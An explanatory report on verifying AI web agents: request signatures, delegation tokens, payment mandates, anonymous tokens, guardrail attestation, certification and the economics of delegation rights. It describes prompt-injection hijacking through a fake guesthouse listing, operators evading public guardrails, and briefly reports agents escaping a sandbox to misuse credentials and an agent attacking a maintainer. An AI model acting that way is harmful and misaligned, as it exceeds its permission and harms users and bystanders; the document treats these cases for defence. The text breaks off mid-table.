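In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, a way to sign web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working-group draft on September 1, 2026, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). The details below follow that draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), and could still change.

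The method uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can make one. Suppose a company called Errand runs the teacher's agent. A request to the guesthouse's website then works like this:

1. Errand publishes its public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website.
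2. When the agent opens a page, Errand's software signs the name of the guesthouse's site and the location of the key file, along with the times at which the signature becomes valid and expires.
3. The request goes out with three extra lines: the signature, a description of what it covers, and the location of the key file.
4. The guesthouse's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that sits in front of it, fetches the key file unless it already has a copy. It then checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired.
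5. If the check succeeds, the site applies whatever policy its owner has chosen for Errand, such as letting the agent in, slowing it down or refusing it.

A signature is much better than the line of text that any visitor can fake, because a scraper that calls itself Errand's agent still can't produce Errand's signature. Errand can also replace its key without losing its reputation, because sites recognise Errand by the location of its key file.

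A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that location signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can buy a domain for about $10, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If sites block that domain, the fraudster can buy another, and the protocol isn't designed to prevent this. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues more generally that knowing an agent's identity doesn't settle whether to give it access.

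Signatures are therefore most useful to operators that already have a good reputation and want to stop others from impersonating them. A guesthouse owner would learn something from Meta's signature but almost nothing from that of a domain registered yesterday.

The signature must include the site's name, but it needn't include the page or the contents of a form. Anyone who gets hold of a minimally signed request can therefore reuse the signature for a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Operators can also sign more of the request, and a site can ask for a one-time number to spot copies.

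Even a genuine signature may not identify the company that a site owner needs to find. In *The age of agents*, Lee describes "signed agents", a category that Cloudflare created in August 2025. Users direct these agents, and the platform that hosts the agent's browser signs the requests. The first group included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Browserbase, which provides remote browsers to other companies. A site owner who receives a request signed by Browserbase knows where to complain, but not which Browserbase customer runs the agent or who asked for the visit.

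Meta has started signing some of Muse's requests. The bot-protection company DataDome first saw the signatures around October 12, but Rijo reports that relatively few requests were signed even at the end of the month. A site that admitted only signed agents would have turned away most of Muse's users.

### A permission for one task

Errand's signature doesn't show that the teacher wants a room, and her password proves too little and lets the agent do too much. *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that she give the agent a separate credential that other parties can check. The credential should let a site verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

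Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems behind "Sign in with Google" buttons and the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. The teacher signs in to an identity provider, a company that can confirm who she is. She registers her agent there, or Errand does it for her in the background. She then issues a *delegation token*, which is a signed permission for that agent. For the Lisbon trip it might contain:

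- the user: her account at the identity provider
- the agent: this copy of Errand's software
- the scope: one room in Lisbon for four nights in May, at no more than $900
- the expiry: midnight on Friday
- a way to check whether she has cancelled it.

The guesthouse's server checks the token and compares the booking with it. If the agent has confused two months and asks for March, the server refuses the booking before any money moves. This is much better than a chargeback, where the guesthouse never sees her instruction.

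An expiry date works even if nobody notices a problem. Cancellation helps when the teacher notices one on Wednesday, but only if the guesthouse checks with the identity provider that the token is still valid. A server that checks only the signature will accept the cancelled token until Friday. Checking with the provider every time is safer, but it's slower and may show the provider everywhere the agent uses the token.

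The credential can also list an agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal and can read text but not watch video. The portal treats the agent as if it had a doctor's abilities, so the agent produces a diagnosis without using a specialist's recording. If the credential listed this limitation, the portal could ask a person to review the recording.

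A scope is only useful if a computer can apply it. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an early draft from March, includes a one-line rule that allows transactions of 50 or less. No such rule can express "somewhere quiet and not too touristy." South and colleagues suggest translating the user's words into formal limits, but the translation could be wrong, for example by turning $900 for the trip into $900 a night. The teacher should see the limits in plain language before she signs them.

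Many systems still give the agent the user's own full-access token, which is simpler but more dangerous. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) explains that anyone who takes over such an agent can reach everything the user can. Red Hat recommends giving the agent only permissions that appear on both the user's list and the agent's own. Under that rule, the teacher's agent can't close her guesthouse account, even though she may, because closing accounts isn't on the agent's list.

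Agents also create other agents to do parts of a job. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers haven't always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. Sites need that distinction so that, if an attacker hijacks the teacher's copy of Errand's agent, they can refuse that copy without refusing a million others. Block, a payments company, built a delegation system for its own software that keeps separate records of the user, the program doing the work, and the part of the user's authority that the program may use.

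All this detail can hurt the user's privacy. If the token includes the $900 limit, the guesthouse learns the most that the teacher will pay, and an owner who was about to offer $700 may ask for more. It would be better for her bank to check the limit and tell the guesthouse only that the payment is acceptable. Flanagan gives a more worrying example, in which a traveller's instructions reveal a medical condition and a job interview that the traveller's employer doesn't know about. She also points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

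### Tying a payment to the user's approval

Purchases suit this approach because a price, a seller and a date are easy to write down. The first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses signed records called *mandates*. If the teacher is there to approve the purchase, the guesthouse signs a cart showing the room, dates and price, and she signs it too, with a key on her device. If she wants the agent to book while she's asleep, she signs an "intent" in advance, which can name acceptable sellers, require a refundable purchase and set an expiry date. The agent then has to find a cart that fits.

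These records clarify the dispute over March. If the teacher signed a cart that said March, she approved the mistake, even if the agent made it. If she signed an intent that said May and the agent bought March anyway, the bank can see the mismatch. Somebody still has to decide who pays, but the bank no longer has to choose between two truthful accounts. A vague intent, such as "a week in spring," would leave the dispute unresolved.

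Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, starts by identifying the agent. Like Mastercard's Agent Pay, it builds on signed web requests. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains how Cloudflare can check these requests for a merchant. Cloudflare looks for the signature, fetches the key if it doesn't have it, and confirms that the signature is within its validity period. In the original version of Visa's protocol, the signature also shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay.

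The signature shows that a registered agent sent the request, but not that the cardholder approved this room at this price. To show her approval, the payment has to come with evidence tied to her decision, such as a card number that only this agent can use and a record of her instructions.

A prepaid budget is a cruder control. Cloudflare (2026) has announced wallets that combine payments with a verifiable identity, and Galilee and colleagues describe an agent that has a budget its user set once and leaves a receipt for every purchase. A $900 budget limits what the teacher can lose, but an agent could still spend all of it on a purchase for the wrong month.

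### Finding one abuser behind a shared agent

None of this yet helps the ticket site with one hoarder among several million Muse users. Under Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle, sites should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a person who arrives through an agent as if they had come directly. Rijo reports that the operator must be accountable too, because an agent can do things no user could.

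Cloudflare's November post also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. Sites differ in what they need to know about their users. A blog can serve readers without knowing anything about them, a ticket seller has to recognise a returning buyer, and a bank needs a legal name.

Cloudflare offers the ticket seller the Hashed User ID. A hash is a calculation that turns text, such as an account name, into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. The same name always gives the same string, so a site can recognise a returning account without displaying the name. Cloudflare generates the IDs on its own network, between the visitor and the site, and Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) presents them as a tool for investigating and blocking account abuse. If one ID has bought 300 tickets through Muse, the site can block that ID and leave other Muse users alone.

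An ID tied to an account can't help where nobody logs in, and the hoarder can open another account. If a company computed the ID by hashing an email address alone, anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for matches. Adding a secret to the calculation prevents this. Using a different secret for each site also stops two sites from comparing their lists.

### Anonymous tokens

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are meant to reveal less. Cloudflare announced the project in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, and the partners plan to submit it for standardisation. A site that has a long history with someone, such as a shop where they have bought things for years, gives their browser anonymous tokens. The browser can later show a token to another site as evidence that a human is involved. Galilee and colleagues expect agents to present the tokens as well.

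Anonymous tokens usually depend on a *blind signature*, which works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The browser puts a random number in the envelope, and the shop signs the outside without seeing the number. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the number, which the browser then takes out. When the guesthouse later receives the number, it can check the signature, but not even the shop can tell which customer the number came from.

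This protects the teacher's privacy but reduces accountability. The guesthouse can't recognise her next time or complain about her agent, so it can control abuse only by limiting the supply of tokens. Suppose each person gets 20 tokens a day and each ticket requires one. A hoarder who wants 1,000 tickets in a day then needs tokens from 50 people, which is inconvenient but possible if people are willing to sell them.

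A critic writing at ai.rud.is (2026) predicts this kind of "token farming" and expects the remedy to be requiring approved hardware, which would take control away from users. PACT could also shut out visitors with no relationship to a token issuer, including archive crawlers and people using the Tor network. These are predictions about a system the partners were still designing, but the supply problem follows from the anonymity itself, so better engineering can't remove it entirely.

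A human's involvement also doesn't make a visit welcome. Cloudflare itself has pointed out that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". A ticket hoarder, for example, is a person and could honestly present a token for each purchase.

### Licence plates for agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat identity as one part of the shared systems that agents need. Most safety research tries to improve the agent, much as driving lessons improve drivers. Chan and colleagues argue that agents also need equivalents of traffic lights, speed cameras and licence plates. These systems would connect an agent's actions to someone responsible, shape how agents deal with others, and help people detect and repair harm.

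Licence plates are a useful model for balancing privacy and accountability. A pedestrian can write down a number without learning the driver's name, and the police can look up the owner after a crash. Similarly, a trusted organisation could hold the name of an agent's operator and release it only when someone has a legal claim. Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom an anonymous person's agent attacked in a blog post, could then have found out whom to hold responsible, and the teacher wouldn't have to give her name to every guesthouse.

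Chan and colleagues also propose channels for reporting incidents and ways to undo an agent's actions. A proper channel might have brought OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach to the right staff sooner. Once the teacher had picked one of her six rooms, an undo function could release the other five.

Many of these systems need wide adoption to work. An agent's ID is useless to a guesthouse whose software can't read it, and operators have little reason to supply IDs that nobody reads. Chan and colleagues note, however, that a system for undoing actions is useful even if few others adopt it.

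### Limits that need no credentials

Site owners can also protect themselves before agents carry credentials. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services and businesses to check an agent's credentials if it has any, and to limit consequential actions either way. The safeguards include spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person the agent acts for, a receipt, and a way to reverse the result.

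Suppose a travel site handles 1,000 bookings, and attackers control five of the accounts making them. Each attacker would spend $2,000, for a total loss of $10,000. If the site asks for confirmation of anything over $300 and the attackers can't give it, they can take at most $1,500. If 200 honest customers make bookings above the cap and each spends 20 seconds confirming, they lose about 67 minutes in total, which is worth it to prevent $8,500 of theft. The cap has to apply to an account's total for the day, or an attacker will split the $2,000 into seven smaller bookings.

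Limits like this can protect bystanders too. A booking site could let each guest hold only two free-cancellation rooms for the same dates. The teacher's agent would then tie up two rooms instead of six, and the site wouldn't need to know it was an agent. However, an agent could still hold six rooms by using three booking sites.

Credentials don't solve that problem, because the teacher did authorise the agent to find her a room. Her permission covers her own money and account, but it can't show that the owners or other travellers agreed to anything. Loosemore gives a real example of authorised requests becoming a burden. Objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. People were using the AI, and no agent was acting by itself, but a check on each person's permission would have let every objection through. Loosemore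 accepts that Know Your Agent won't deal with all of this demand.

### Agents that don't declare themselves

Loosemore's summary diagram includes the rule "No signature, no entry." A site can apply that rule to a special entrance for agents, but not to its ordinary pages, because the teacher doesn't sign her requests when she browses by herself. An agent working in her browser can therefore enter without a signature too. Loosemore recognises this elsewhere in the briefing and tells organisations to treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a human is clicking.

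Bot filters give operators a reason to disguise their agents, and signing requests doesn't by itself remove that reason. According to Lee, Cloudflare's own remote browser signs its requests, but they always receive a bot score of 1, the score for traffic that Cloudflare is certain is automated. A site that blocks low scores will therefore block these requests unless it makes an exception for signed agents.

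A local agent also can't reliably prove its own identity, because its owner, or an attacker who takes it over, can change its software. 1Password, which sells password-management software, suggests that a separate trusted app on the same computer hold a key tied to the device and confirm the agent's identity. This would help OpenClaw users who want sites to recognise their agents, but it wouldn't identify agents whose owners don't want them recognised.

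### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

A thief who steals Errand's private key can pose as Errand on every site that trusts it. Errand can remove the matching public key from its file, but a site with a saved copy may accept the thief's signatures until it fetches the file again. A stolen delegation token is less dangerous because it covers one task and expires on Friday. *Securing non-human identities*, by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, recommends narrow permissions like these and automatically cancelling leaked credentials, such as those OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face.

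Hijacking is harder to stop because the attacker doesn't have to steal anything. Suppose an attacker lists a fake guesthouse in Lisbon at $899 for the teacher's dates and hides an instruction in the listing that makes her agent choose it. She loses $899, and every check succeeds because Errand's signature is valid and she did authorise a room in Lisbon in May for up to $900.

| Situation | Check of the operator's signature | Check of the user's permission | Site's own cap |
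|---|---|---|---|
| Thief has the operator's key but no permission from a user | Passes | Fails | Limits the loss |
| Undeclared agent works in the user's browser | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Limits the loss |
| Hijacked agent goes beyond its permission | Passes | Fails | Limits the loss |
| Hijacked agent stays within its permission | Passes | Passes | Limits the loss |

Signatures might not have identified the agents in the Hugging Face attack either. Those agents had escaped from their sandbox, so if OpenAI had signed traffic at its normal exit, they would have bypassed the signing.

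The cap in the last column works only if a hijacked agent can't approve its own purchases. Many sites confirm an action by emailing the customer a code, and personal agents often have access to their users' email. An attacker who controlled the teacher's agent could have it read the code and enter it. Requiring her fingerprint on her phone, with the name of the guesthouse on the screen, would at least leave the decision to her, though she might still approve a fake guesthouse if it looked nice.

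## Can an agent prove that its guardrails are working?

The guesthouse owner can't tell from Errand's signature or the teacher's token how the agent will behave. If Errand promises that its agents never load the same page more than once an hour, the owner can't look inside Errand's servers to check. The value of the promise therefore depends largely on how hard it would be for Errand to fake the evidence for it.

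A statement on Errand's own website is very easy to fake. A lie would embarrass a famous company, but only if someone discovered it. An outside audit is harder to fake, because Errand has to pay for it and either mislead the auditor, find a lenient one, or change the agent afterwards. Attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement about the program it is running, is the hardest to fake.

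| Evidence | What a dishonest operator has to do | What genuine evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own statement | Write something false | Whether any of it is true |
| Audit certificate | Mislead the auditor, pick a lenient one, or change the agent later | How the agent behaves today |
| Attestation | Defeat the hardware's protections or get hold of its signing key | Whether the guardrail is any good |

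### How proof-of-guardrail works

In March 2026, researchers at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California released a way to use attestation for agents. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) describes an operator that wants to keep its agent's design secret but still prove that a public guardrail checked the agent's output.

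The method needs a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the person running the machine can't read or change. Phones use similar hardware to protect fingerprint checks. Engineers call the sealed area an enclave. If Errand adopted the method, it would work like this:

1. Errand publishes a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings, so anyone can read the code.
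2. Errand loads the wrapper into an enclave. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, called its *measurement*. Changing a single line of the wrapper produces a different measurement.
3. Errand then loads its own agent, including its secret instructions. The hardware doesn't measure the agent, but everything that goes into or out of it has to pass through the wrapper.
4. When the agent produces a message, the wrapper asks the hardware for a signed document. The document contains the measurement, plus a hash of the message and of the input that led to it.
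5. The recipient checks the signature against a certificate that the cloud company publishes. The recipient also works out the measurement from the published code, hashes the messages, and compares both results with the document.

If everything matches, the published wrapper handled that message. Errand can't attach an old document to a new message, because the hashes would differ.

Jin and colleagues tried to cheat the checks by altering a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. The checks caught every attempt. These trials show that the checking works as designed, but they didn't include an attack on the hardware, which the method assumes is sound.

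### The test with OpenClaw

The researchers ran OpenClaw agents on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of this hardware, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the model. Their two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, an AI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

The work took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, depending on the task, and Jin and colleagues report an average of 34%. In the slowest comparison, writing a reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. These percentages are rough because reply times varied so much. Producing the signed document added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took five thousandths of a second. Nobody booking a hotel would notice these delays.

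The machine with an enclave cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), against $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month) for a small server that can run OpenClaw without one. An enclave requires a larger machine because it has to hold in memory everything the guardrail needs, including an operating system.

Errand couldn't pay for a separate machine for each customer out of a $20 subscription. If 50 customers could share one, it would cost $2.80 per customer, but the researchers didn't measure how many agents a machine could serve.

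### Why this isn't proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. On the researchers' test data, Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of unsafe text, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was fine. At that rate, it would let through 46 of every 100 unsafe messages, each with a valid proof. Loki did better, catching 81% of false claims.

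Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest operator can test different wordings in private until one gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers while still attaching its guardrail proof.

The agent also runs inside the enclave, next to the program meant to restrain it. If the wrapper has a security flaw, the agent could run commands there and get around the guardrail. The paper suggests letting operators add only text instructions to the wrapper, not executable code.

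The proof in the test also didn't cover Llama Guard, which ran on an outside company's server instead of in the enclave. The wrapper sent text to that server and waited for a verdict. With the right precautions, the proof can show that the wrapper contacted the genuine service, but not what the service was running, so the recipient has to decide whether to trust the service.

This method suits Errand's promise about page loads better than a judgement about harmful text, because a program can count requests exactly. But Errand could run ten guarded copies of its agent, each loading the page once an hour. It could also use an unguarded copy to watch prices and a guarded one only to book. To prevent this, the guesthouse would have to ask for proof with every page load and be able to tell when several copies were working for the same person.

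Jin and colleagues recommend that recipients accept proofs only for guardrails that the security community considers best practice. An auditor therefore still has to examine the guardrail.

### What an audit certificate covers

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the July 2026 text of the standard. That version has 51 requirements, some optional, covering privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

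Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps in a company's policies and safeguards, helps the company fix them, and then tests the agent. The tests include attempts to mislead the agent with prompt injection and to make it leak data or misuse its tools. The auditor then examines all the evidence. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

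An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. By comparison, UL's *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026) offer a certificate valid for three years.

Three months is still a long time between outside tests, because software can change overnight. AIUC-1 requires a company to decide in advance which changes need formal approval, and to name someone who is accountable for each. The standard's list includes switching models, major changes to the agent's instructions, adding or removing guardrails, and anything that moves test results by about 10% in either direction. The company has to test such changes before release, but it does this testing itself. If Errand replaces its model the day after a quarterly test, customers could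 use the new version for almost three months before an outsider tests it.

That list doesn't include new tools by name, though under the standard an agent should be able to call only approved ones. AIUC goes further in its advice to financial regulators, recommending that a change of model, tools, permissions or memory trigger a fresh assessment of whatever the change affects.

The standard is also written mainly for the businesses that buy agents. It includes some protections for outsiders, such as telling people when they are dealing with AI and limiting how fast an agent can use its tools. But it requires companies to stop outsiders from scraping their AI services, and it sets no limit on the load an agent may put on somebody else's website.

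Certifiers acknowledge some of these limits. AIUC states that certification doesn't guarantee safety. UL's *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) include a similar disclaimer for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A company can earn that certificate for having good procedures, even if no one has tried to trick its agent.

### Who pays the examiner

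In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser raises the problem that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates, and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps applicants fix their shortcomings before their tests.

The company seeking the certificate has a good deal of control too. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which agent to submit and where its boundaries lie. It also chooses its auditor. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, but it now has competitors, including BSI, which offers the *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Auditors who want repeat business have a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness.

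Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings came out too high. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on claims against agents they shouldn't have certified. This argument is reasonable to the extent that AIUC itself bears those losses.

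Nobody has yet published evidence on whether agents with an AIUC-1 certificate do less harm than agents without one. Good evidence about an older certificate with a similar payment arrangement isn't encouraging.

### Edelman's study of trust seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

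He compared TRUSTe's member list with SiteAdvisor's data on about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor was a company that tested sites automatically. Its software gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on an isolated virtual computer and scanned them for spyware. Neither visitors nor TRUSTe could easily see these things.

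| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal is useful only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones. In his data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this should have been more suspicious of a site with the seal.

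BBBOnLine, a competing seal, examined applicants in more detail and did better. But the sample had only three bad sites, so the difference between its members and other sites could be due to chance.

TRUSTe disputed an earlier version of the findings, arguing that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy and that some of the bad sites Edelman had named were no longer members. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. If SiteAdvisor was too harsh on every site, both groups would score worse, and this wouldn't explain the gap between them. But the gap could be explained if SiteAdvisor was harshest on complicated sites and TRUSTe's members had more of those. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and TRUSTe's members still came out worse.

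A fairer objection is that the two organisations measured different things. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman answers that ordinary visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. A guesthouse owner could easily make the same mistake with an agent by taking a certificate about data leaks as a promise about page loads.

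### Why a lax seal attracts the wrong applicants

Suppose a seal costs $5,000. An honest, well-known shop gains only $3,000 in sales from it, because most customers already trust the shop. A dishonest shop gains $15,000, because the seal reassures people who would otherwise stay away. If both can get the seal just by paying and filling in a form, only the dishonest shop will buy it. A real inspection changes this, because the dishonest shop must either give up the practices that make it money or fail the inspection.

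To check sites, TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves and on complaints from users. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It earned a fee only for the sites it certified.

The seal may have survived because many honest sites, including Microsoft and eBay, had it too. Edelman suggests that visitors form their opinion of a seal from its early, reputable members and are slow to revise it, so later members can benefit from a reputation they didn't earn. TRUSTe's history fits this explanation. None of its 28 certified sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 sites were by January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, though, so this trend is less certain than his main result.

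### What would stop this happening with agents

AIUC-1 avoids TRUSTe's worst mistake because somebody tests the agent instead of taking the company's word for it. But as with TRUSTe, companies pay for their own certification, so much depends on whether AIUC is willing to fail them. An outsider could judge this if certifiers published how many applicants they reject, which certificates they revoke, and how each agent scored. Edelman proposed that regulators make certifiers publish the complaints they receive, and that careless certifiers face legal liability.

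Websites could also repeat Edelman's comparison. He needed SiteAdvisor because nobody else had measured the sites' behaviour, but a booking site has records of how many pages each agent loaded and how many of its orders ended in dispute. In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 agent visits came from guarded agents. Suppose 30 of those 60 visits carry a certificate, as do 25 of the 40 from unguarded agents. Only 55% of certified visits then come from guarded agents, compared with 60% of all agent visits. A site that earns $2 per guarded visit and loses $6 per unguarded one would lose $90 by admitting only certified agents. Sites could detect this from a few months of records if they pooled them and the agents identified themselves.

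Combining an audit with an attestation can also make up for the weaknesses of each. An auditor could test Errand's wrapper, confirm that it enforces the hourly limit, and publish the wrapper's measurement. The hardware would then show with each request that the tested wrapper was running. If Errand changed the wrapper the day after the audit, the measurement would stop matching, and sites would know immediately rather than at the next quarterly test. This wouldn't detect a change to a model on another company's server.

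Strict checking takes time, and BBBOnLine struggled to keep up. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually stopped accepting new ones. Agents may be easier to examine, because a certifier can run the same automated tests on a thousand of them, but new operators can appear much faster than auditors can read their paperwork.

### Agents on ordinary laptops

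All the attestation described so far happens in a data centre. Culea (2026), in *Delegated authority, running locally*, points out that a typical consumer laptop can't offer the same guarantee. Many laptops have a secure chip, but here it only protects keys and doesn't prove which program is trying to use them.

1Password, where Culea works, proposes instead that a trusted app confirm a local agent's identity. Each time the agent needs a credential, the app uses the operating system to check who published the agent's program and whether anyone has altered it. If the results are satisfactory, the app issues a credential that lasts at most ten minutes. A service can trust this more on a laptop managed by an employer than on a home computer. Culea calls the design aspirational and says it narrows the gap without closing it, although 1Password has built parts of it into a product for Claude.

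An agent's guardrails are harder to prove than its identity. The publisher's signature covers the program file, but an OpenClaw agent's behaviour also depends on its skills, its settings and the rules its owner has written. The teacher could remove a spending limit from those rules without changing the signed program. If she changed the program itself, the signature would no longer match, and she would have no proof to show a website, even if her version was safer.

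She could move her agent to a rented server with an enclave, roughly the setup Jin and colleagues tested, but $140 a month is a lot to pay for help with a $900 trip. It would be cheaper to keep the agent on her laptop and send only its bookings through a guarded cloud program shared by many people. The guesthouse could then check that a booking had passed through the guardrail, but it couldn't check this for pages the agent loads directly from her laptop.

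## Who should decide whether an agent gets in?

Suppose Errand signs its requests, can show that the teacher gave it permission to book one room in Lisbon, and can prove that its hourly page limit works. A booking site can still turn Errand's agent away, because nothing obliges the site to accept this evidence. Errand will take that risk into account when it decides how much to spend on guardrails.

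*Delegation Rights* treats this as a question about control of the teacher's account. She may already search and book on the site by hand, and someone has to decide whether she may have software do it for her. The paper compares three answers:

- Under *platform control*, the site can refuse any agent for any reason.
- Under *user control*, she has a right to send an agent and the site has to accept it.
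- Under *certified delegation*, the site has to accept agents that meet a set standard and can refuse the rest.

The proposed right is narrow. The agent can never do more than its user could do herself, and she can withdraw her permission at any time.

### Dividing the gains

The three parties in the model are a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each invests before they bargain over the value that the agent's work creates. The teacher works out her preferences and how to supervise the agent, Errand adapts its agent to the site and adds safeguards, and the site improves its fraud checks and capacity. None of them can recover what they invest.

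The paper divides that value with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Imagine the three parties entering a room one at a time. Each is credited with whatever it adds to what the parties already in the room could produce, and its share is the average credit over all six possible orders. For the provider, this works out as

[2 × (value of all three) + (user and provider) + (provider and platform) − 2 × (user and platform)] / 6

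Suppose the teacher (the user), the provider and the site (the platform) together produce a value of 12. The teacher and the site can produce 3 without the provider, because she can book by hand. The provider and the site can also produce 3 without the teacher's set-up work, perhaps by building an assistant into the site. If the site may refuse agents, the teacher and the provider produce nothing without it.

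The platform enters first in two of the six orders and adds nothing. It enters second in two and adds 3. In the remaining two it enters last and adds the full 12, because the user and the provider can do nothing without it. Its share is (0 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 12 + 12)/6 = 5, which leaves 3.5 for each of the other two.

Now suppose the user and the provider can get 3 without the platform's agreement. A platform that enters last adds only 9, and its share falls to 4.

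| | User | Provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform may refuse the agent | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| User and provider can secure 3 without it | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The right to refuse is worth 1 to the platform here, even though the platform never uses it and the total stays at 12.

### Why a veto discourages investment

The total is no longer fixed at 12 once the parties anticipate the bargain. Suppose Errand could spend 1.1 on a better agent, raising the joint value from 12 to 15. If the platform can refuse agents, Errand's share would rise from 3.5 to 4.5. That gain of 1 is less than the 1.1 Errand would spend, so it doesn't invest, and the three parties together forgo a gain of 3.

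With user control, the better agent would also be worth more without the platform's help, say 4.5 instead of 3. Errand's share then rises from 4 to 5.25, so the investment pays. Economists call the first situation *hold-up*. One side spends money it can't recover, and the other can then demand a larger share by threatening to walk away. User control reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Errand would still reject an improvement that cost 2 and added 3, because it would collect only part of the gain.

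### The risk that remains

The model also subtracts the cost of harm to the platform and to outsiders:

K = ρ0/(1 + ρ1·i)

Here i is the provider's investment, ρ0 is the expected harm if it invests nothing, and ρ1 measures how effectively investment reduces harm. The earlier guardrail example used the same kind of curve, with ρ0 at $100 and ρ1 at 1. In the paper's main simulation ρ0 is 0.15 and ρ1 is 2, so one unit of investment cuts the harm from 0.15 to 0.05, and a second unit cuts it only to 0.03.

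The provider receives a third of any change in the joint value, so it receives a third of the benefit when harm falls. Giving the user control doesn't change that fraction. In the guardrail example, an operator that bore a third of the harm would spend about $4.77 instead of $9, and expected harm would be about $17 instead of $10.

Even a third is too high, because the model assumes that its three parties split the losses from all harm, including harm to outsiders. In reality, the traveller who loses a guesthouse room has no part in the bargain, and neither Errand nor the teacher loses anything when it happens. The model therefore probably understates how much risk user control leaves with bystanders.

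### Certified delegation

The third regime sets a ceiling on K. A provider whose agent is under the ceiling gets the bargaining position it would have under user control. A provider whose agent is over it gets the position it would have under platform control. Since K depends on investment, the ceiling works as a minimum investment:

i = (ρ0/ceiling − 1)/ρ1

With a ceiling of 0.0305, the provider has to invest about 1.96.

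In the made-up bargain, crossing that line raises what Errand gets from 3.5 to 4, a gain of 0.5. If certification costs Errand more than 0.5 beyond what it would have spent anyway, it stays uncertified and the site can keep refusing it. A stricter standard therefore reduces harm only as long as providers still apply for certification.

The simulations in *Delegation Rights* illustrate how the model behaves. They aren't estimates of any real market, because the paper chose the numbers instead of measuring them. The main one gives these results:

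| Regime | Provider's investment | Total welfare | Shortfall from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.89 | 10.90 | |
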